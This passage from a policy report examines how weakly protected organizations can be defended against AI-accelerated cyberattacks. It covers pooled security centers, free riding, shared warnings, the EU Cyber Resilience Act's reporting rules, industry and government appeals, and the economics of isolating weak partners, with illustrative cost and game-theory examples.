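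Standards also lag behind attacks. The Act's design rules take effect three years after the Act itself, while the cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warn that assumptions about risk can go out of date in months (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). Automatic updates and the duty to repair flaws without delay can keep up with new attacks, but detailed technical standards are more likely to fall behind. Under the Act, a product that meets the official standards is presumed to be secure enough, even if attackers have since found a way around them.

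### Sharing the cost of a security team

Product rules do little for a school with a badly configured network and nobody to look after it. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) proposes expanding the services that already help such organizations. These include university clinics, state volunteer corps, and regional security operations centers, whose staff help many organizations at once. Ann Cleaveland directs a cybersecurity center at the University of California, Berkeley, and chairs a consortium of the clinics, so she has a stake in the idea.

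Sharing a center makes sense because watching a network around the clock has a high fixed cost. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees. At an illustrative $100,000 each, that is $500,000 a year, which a rural water utility can't pay. If 200 organizations split the cost, each would pay $2,500 a year. Cleaveland gives no actual costs.

A center could also solve some of the problems with access to AI models. Cleaveland wants AI companies to give these centers early access to defensive models. A center might qualify once for the less restricted models and then test the networks of hundreds of organizations that couldn't qualify on their own.

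Existing services target the right organizations, but their reach is uneven. Centers in Arizona, Texas, Oregon and several other states help public agencies and community organizations for free. Indiana's CyberTrack program has reached schools, libraries and local governments in most of the state's counties. Volunteer groups have deployed thousands of people, but Cleaveland estimates that millions of community organizations are poorly protected. If 5,000 volunteers each helped four organizations a year, they would need 50 years to reach one million.

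Cleaveland reports one measured result, from the Cyber Readiness Institute. Water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security program as those that worked alone. This fits the botnet trial, in which sending people instructions achieved little. But completing a program doesn't necessarily prevent break-ins. A threefold increase could also mean going from 5% to 15% or from 30% to 90%, and the first would still leave most utilities without a finished program.

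Pooled services can't fix every flaw that affects their clients. Cleaveland describes how an attack on Canvas, a program for schools and universities, disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. The attackers exploited a flaw in the shared software, so a better security team at each school probably wouldn't have prevented it.

### Does free help replace the client's own effort?

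Organizations may do less for themselves once somebody else is protecting them. In the earlier three-defender example, C has a unit cost of 0.5 and chooses an effort of 0.69, which gives it a safety of 0.50. Suppose a pooled service adds 0.5 units of effort for free. If C then cuts its own effort to 0.19, it saves money, but its safety stays at 0.50 and anyone who depends on C is no safer.

A service can avoid this in two ways. It can add 1.32, more than C would ever have done, in which case C stops its own effort but safety still rises to 0.73. Or it can coach C and halve the cost of C's effort, in which case C doubles its effort to 1.39 and safety rises to 0.75. So making a client's own work easier should help more than doing a small amount of work for it. The danger is also smaller for organizations that were doing nothing, because they have no effort to cut.

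Centers could require clients to install patches and use strong logins in return for help. This would limit free riding, but a strict requirement would exclude the organizations that most need the service. A center would exclude fewer of them if it first helped clients meet the requirement and then expected them to keep meeting it.

Monitoring may also shift attackers toward attacks that defenders can't detect in time, such as irreversible payments. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker splits a fixed amount of effort between these attacks and detectable ones, and better detection moves effort toward the undetectable kind. Suppose both kinds start out equally harmful and harm grows with the square root of effort. If monitoring halves the harm that a given amount of effort causes through detectable attacks, harm from undetectable attacks rises by 26%, but total harm still falls by 21%. Monitoring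 is therefore worth having here, unless the irreversible attacks are much worse. Strict limits on what an account can pay or delete would address those attacks more directly.

Pooling also creates a shared point of failure. An intruder who takes over a center's tools could reach all its clients, much as the ConnectWise attackers tried to do.

### Sharing warnings

Defenders can also pool information. Firms in many industries, including banking and health care, belong to sector bodies that pass on signs of attack, such as the internet addresses an intruder used. One firm's discovery can protect everyone, as in a best-shot game, provided the others can act on it.

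Suppose attackers can break into any of the 100 firms in a sector and attack ten a day. If the first ten victims warn the others overnight and everyone blocks the attack, the other 90 are safe. If a fifth of the firms have nobody to act on the warning, the attackers also get into 18 of those 90, for a total of 28. Sharing the warning still prevents 72 break-ins, but it doesn't protect the weakest firms, the ones that couldn't act on it.

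AI makes fast warnings more important. If attackers try all 100 firms on the first day, an overnight warning comes too late to help any of them. Warnings would have to go straight to software that can block the attack, and a pooled center could run that software for firms with no security staff.

Firms also have reasons to keep quiet, because reporting can embarrass them while mostly helping others. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report exploited flaws and providing that a report alone can't increase their liability. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the national response team that receives a report passes it to teams in the other countries where the product is on sale, though it can delay this for security reasons. Manufacturers must also tell affected users what they can do.

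The reports go through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* shows that the platform is already in use, though stewards don't have to report yet. Evidence on whether the system helps will take longer, since ENISA's first required report on trends in these notices isn't due until September 2028. The duty covers flaws and incidents that affect products, so a shop that has an ordinary break-in doesn't have to report it under this law.

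### Appeals from companies and governments

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter making the case for collective defense, according to Crellin (2026) in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* puts the count at more than 150 organizations besides OpenAI.

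OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, focuses heavily on weak defenders. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, security companies to give hands-on help, and AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding". It also suggests judging progress by how many organizations are protected, which is a better measure than how many have access to a model. But it contains no sums, deadlines or binding promises. OpenAI's separate $1 billion program for defenders with few resources is a real commitment.

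The Five Eyes statement of June 22 is also an appeal. The leaders of the five countries' cyber agencies ask organizations to reduce unnecessary access to their systems, install patches faster, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen logins and prepare for incidents. The advice is good, but they address it to boards and executives. A volunteer fire department has neither and needs someone to carry out these steps.

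Appeals can still be useful if they give defenders a clear target. In Carlsson and colleagues' weakest-link experiment, nonbinding pledges worked well only when players knew how much each member had to give. The letter calls on organizations to raise their standards but doesn't specify how far, and the Five Eyes statement sets no deadline for installing a patch. A pledge to install every critical patch within two days, with published data on who did, would be closer to the pledges that worked in the experiment.

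Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes more cooperation among middle powers, meaning countries other than the US and China. They would share threat information, support cross-border response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Countries such as Switzerland and Singapore could host private channels for use in a crisis. Each country could instead align with one of the two superpowers, but Chatham House warns that this wouldn't guarantee access to the best models in an emergency. Washington restricted two Anthropic models later that month, which supported the warning.

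So far this is a proposal that binds no country, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Chatham House cites the 2017 worm that disrupted English hospitals and hit more than 200,000 computers as a lesson in working together, but one researcher stopped it by finding a kill switch, which was closer to a best-shot defense. International response teams would matter more for poorly protected countries that have no such researcher, if richer members agreed to send them.

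### When it is cheaper to cut off a weak member

A careful firm may prefer to disconnect a badly protected partner instead of helping it, which is the digital version of Brooks's inner wall. If it would cost $50,000 to bring a small supplier up to standard but $10,000 to cut its direct connection and exchange files more slowly, a single customer should cut the connection.

If the supplier has 20 customers, cutting it off costs them $10,000 each, or $200,000 in total, while fixing its security costs $50,000. They could each pay $2,500 toward the repair and save $7,500. But each would rather the others paid, and no customer would spend $50,000 alone to avoid a $10,000 cost. A sector body or regulator could collect the money, or the supplier could do the work and raise its prices slightly.

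Isolation also leaves the weak member as exposed as before. That may not matter much to the others if they shared only a network connection. But Cleaveland points out that hospitals need water, and a hospital that blocks every message from its water utility still has to close wards if an attack stops the supply. Disconnecting can't protect the other defenders from losing a service like this, so somebody has to improve the utility's security.

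Temporary isolation can be part of the repair, as when internet providers quarantine infected customers until they clean their devices. Permanent divisions between networks also limit the damage while the weak members catch up. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attack that would reach 80% of a network from one entry point reaches only 8% if the network is divided into ten isolated segments. An attacker who gets into all ten can still reach 80%, however, and AI makes it easier to try them all. Nagaraj and Lee therefore advise giving the segments separate logins and suppliers, so that an attacker has to break into each one individually.
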